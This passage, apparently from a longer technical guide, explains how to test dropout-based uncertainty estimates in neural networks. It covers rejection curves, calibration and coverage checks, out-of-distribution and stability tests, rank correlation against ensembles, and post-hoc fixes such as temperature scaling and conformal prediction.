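| Lowest 200 | 2 | 20 |

Suppose the user sends the 20% of inputs with the most disagreement to a person who always answers correctly. With the useful score, the person corrects 70 of the 100 errors, and the error rate among the other 800 inputs falls to 3.75%. With the useless score, the person corrects about 20 errors, the same as if the user had picked 200 inputs at random, and the error rate among the rest stays at 10%. That count of 20 typically varies by about four by chance, so correcting 23 errors would not show that a score is useful.

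A rejection curve repeats this calculation for every share of inputs the user might send to a person, and plots the error rate among the remaining inputs against the share rejected. The curve should fall steadily, and a flat one means the score is useless. A curve that falls at first and then levels off means some errors have low disagreement, so rejecting more inputs won't find them efficiently.

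The curve doesn't determine where to set the threshold. In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) set it so that the system rejects a chosen share of correct predictions on validation data. They ignore the known errors because those may not resemble the errors that will occur in use. They then take the harmonic mean of the share of inputs accepted and the accuracy on those inputs.

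That combined number is useful for comparing two scores that reject about the same share of inputs, but not for deciding whether to reject any. In the invented example, it is 0.874 for the useful score and 0.847 for the useless one, but 0.947 if the user accepts everything, errors included.

The user should draw a second curve for the top softmax output of one ordinary pass, which costs almost nothing. In the 2022 comparison, with a threshold that rejected about 10% of correct predictions, the results were close:

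| Test images | Dropout votes: accepted | Dropout votes: accuracy on accepted | One pass: accepted | One pass: accuracy on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 90% | 83% | 89% |
| Traffic signs | 69% | 98% | 74% | 96% |
| Corrupted digits | 52% | 96% | 49% | 96% |

In the tests that involved full training, neither method consistently ranked ahead. If the two curves overlap on the user's own data, the extra passes aren't helping to find errors.

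### Testing calibration and coverage

For a classifier, the user groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. Osawa and colleagues used 20 groups. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. A group with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% correct predictions has a gap of 0.1. For numerical predictions, the user measures coverage, the share of true values that fall within the error bars, as Chavare did. Error bars meant to cover 95% of true values fail this test if they cover only 60%, or if they are so wide that they cover all of them.

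Calibration is a separate requirement from ranking. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence scores can't be used to find its mistakes.

An overall figure can also hide failures on unusual inputs, because most test examples are typical. *Calibrated and uncertain?* avoided this by calculating the measures separately for the sparse outer region of its artificial data. The neural networks, including the dropout network, were well calibrated there only when their extrapolation happened to match the true probabilities. The match was almost perfect on one of the two datasets, so a good result in one sparse region may be luck. The study's ranking of the methods also depended on the calibration measure used, which is a reason to report more than one.

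### Testing unfamiliar inputs and repeated training

The remaining tests require extra training runs. To check whether the committee is more uncertain about kinds of data missing from its training set, the user removes one kind, retrains, and measures the uncertainty on the removed examples. With a digit classifier, the user could remove every 7, set an uncertainty threshold that flags 10% of the other digits, and calculate the share of 7s that exceed it. If that share is also close to 10%, the committee's uncertainty doesn't distinguish 7s from familiar digits. In regression, the user can remove a middle range of one input and check whether the spread of predictions is wider inside the gap than at its edges. If the spread stays flat across the gap, as it did in the gap experiments, the committee has failed the test.

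A gap in the data tests only one kind of unfamiliarity, so some test inputs should also lie outside the data's range. Nemani and colleagues placed 200 points far outside their two clusters, and both the dropout committee and a deep ensemble wrongly gave them low uncertainty. A Gaussian process did not.

The user has to compare uncertainty scores on unfamiliar inputs with scores on familiar ones, because both can be high. Osawa and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then showed them pictures of house numbers and of indoor and outdoor scenes. The dropout committee's predictive entropy was generally high on these pictures, but it was also high on familiar images. When the unfamiliar inputs come from a class left out of training, the result applies to the training method and not to the finished network, which will have seen that class, so it helps to repeat the test with a second class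 left out.

Before the stability test, the user should check that two committees from the same network agree, so that noise from the masks isn't mistaken for an effect of training. The user then trains the network two or three times with different random starting weights and scores the same inputs each time. The user can also add a run with a slightly different dropout rate and one with longer training, since both were among the changes that altered the maps by Nemani and colleagues. A simple way to compare runs is to count how many inputs their top-scoring lists share. If each run picks the 200 highest scores out of 1,000, two unrelated rankings would share about 40 inputs. An overlap of 150 is reassuring, but an overlap of 60 means that most of the selection depends on the training run.

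Reporting only the best training run hides how much results vary between runs. *Calibrated and uncertain?*, for example, trained each type of network 20 times and used the one with the lowest validation loss for its main results.

Finally, the user can compare the committee with a small ensemble on a sample of inputs. The networks from the stability test can serve as the ensemble, with dropout off, provided they share the same settings. Rank correlation measures how similarly the two methods order the inputs. If dᵢ is the difference between input i's two ranks and there are n inputs without ties, it is

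ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ²/(n(n² − 1)).

Suppose the committee ranks five inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the ensemble ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The user should calculate ρ separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a combined value can be high even when the rankings disagree on the unfamiliar ones.

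Three networks give a noisy ranking, so even a good committee won't reach a correlation of 1. A low correlation also doesn't show which method is wrong, since separately trained networks can share an error, as they did in the crash study. The most informative inputs are those that the ensemble ranks high for uncertainty and the committee ranks low. If the network gets many of these wrong, the committee is missing errors that separate training would reveal, and the reduced training may not be worth the missed errors.

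### Repairs after training

A committee that ranks inputs well but has the wrong spread or confidence doesn't need retraining. For numerical predictions, the user can multiply every variance by one constant, as Ledda and colleagues did. This corrects the overall width of the error bars, but 95% error bars may still not cover 95% of new values, because the errors may not follow a normal distribution and new data may differ.

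Temperature scaling does a similar job for classifiers. It divides the logarithms of the committee's average probabilities by a constant, the temperature, and a softmax converts the results back into probabilities. With a temperature of 2, a two-class confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.67. The most likely class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting the temperature can't worsen the log-likelihood on the examples used to fit it, since a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee good calibration on those or any other examples.

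Conformal prediction gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the user wants intervals that cover 90% of true values and has 99 held-out examples. The steps are:

1. Divide each example's absolute error by the committee's standard deviation for that example.
2. Sort the 99 ratios and take the 90th smallest, q.
3. For a new input with prediction ŷ and standard deviation σ, report the interval ŷ ± qσ.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted list. The ratio therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than q, in which case the interval contains the true value. The argument doesn't require normal errors, a Bayesian posterior or even a good network. For classifiers, a similar method produces a set of labels, such as "cat or dog", that contains the right one at least 90% of the time.

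The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. If half of the inputs are easy and half are hard, the intervals could cover 99% of the easy ones but 81% of the hard ones and still cover 90% overall. The guarantee also fails if the data change after the user calculates q, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner. It therefore does not apply to the unfamiliar inputs for which people most want a warning.

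None of these repairs can correct a wrong ranking. Multiplying every variance by the same constant leaves the inputs in the same order, and so does temperature scaling with two classes. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of some inputs, but one constant for all inputs carries no information about which answers are wrong. Conformal prediction multiplies each standard deviation by the same q, so if the committee gives a hard input a smaller σ than an easy one, the hard input also gets the narrower interval. In the invented example, the person who receives the 200 inputs with the highest useless scores would still find only about 20 errors after any rescaling. To find more, the user has to change how the inputs are ranked, by trying a different score, dropout rate or placement of the dropout layers, or by training separate networks.
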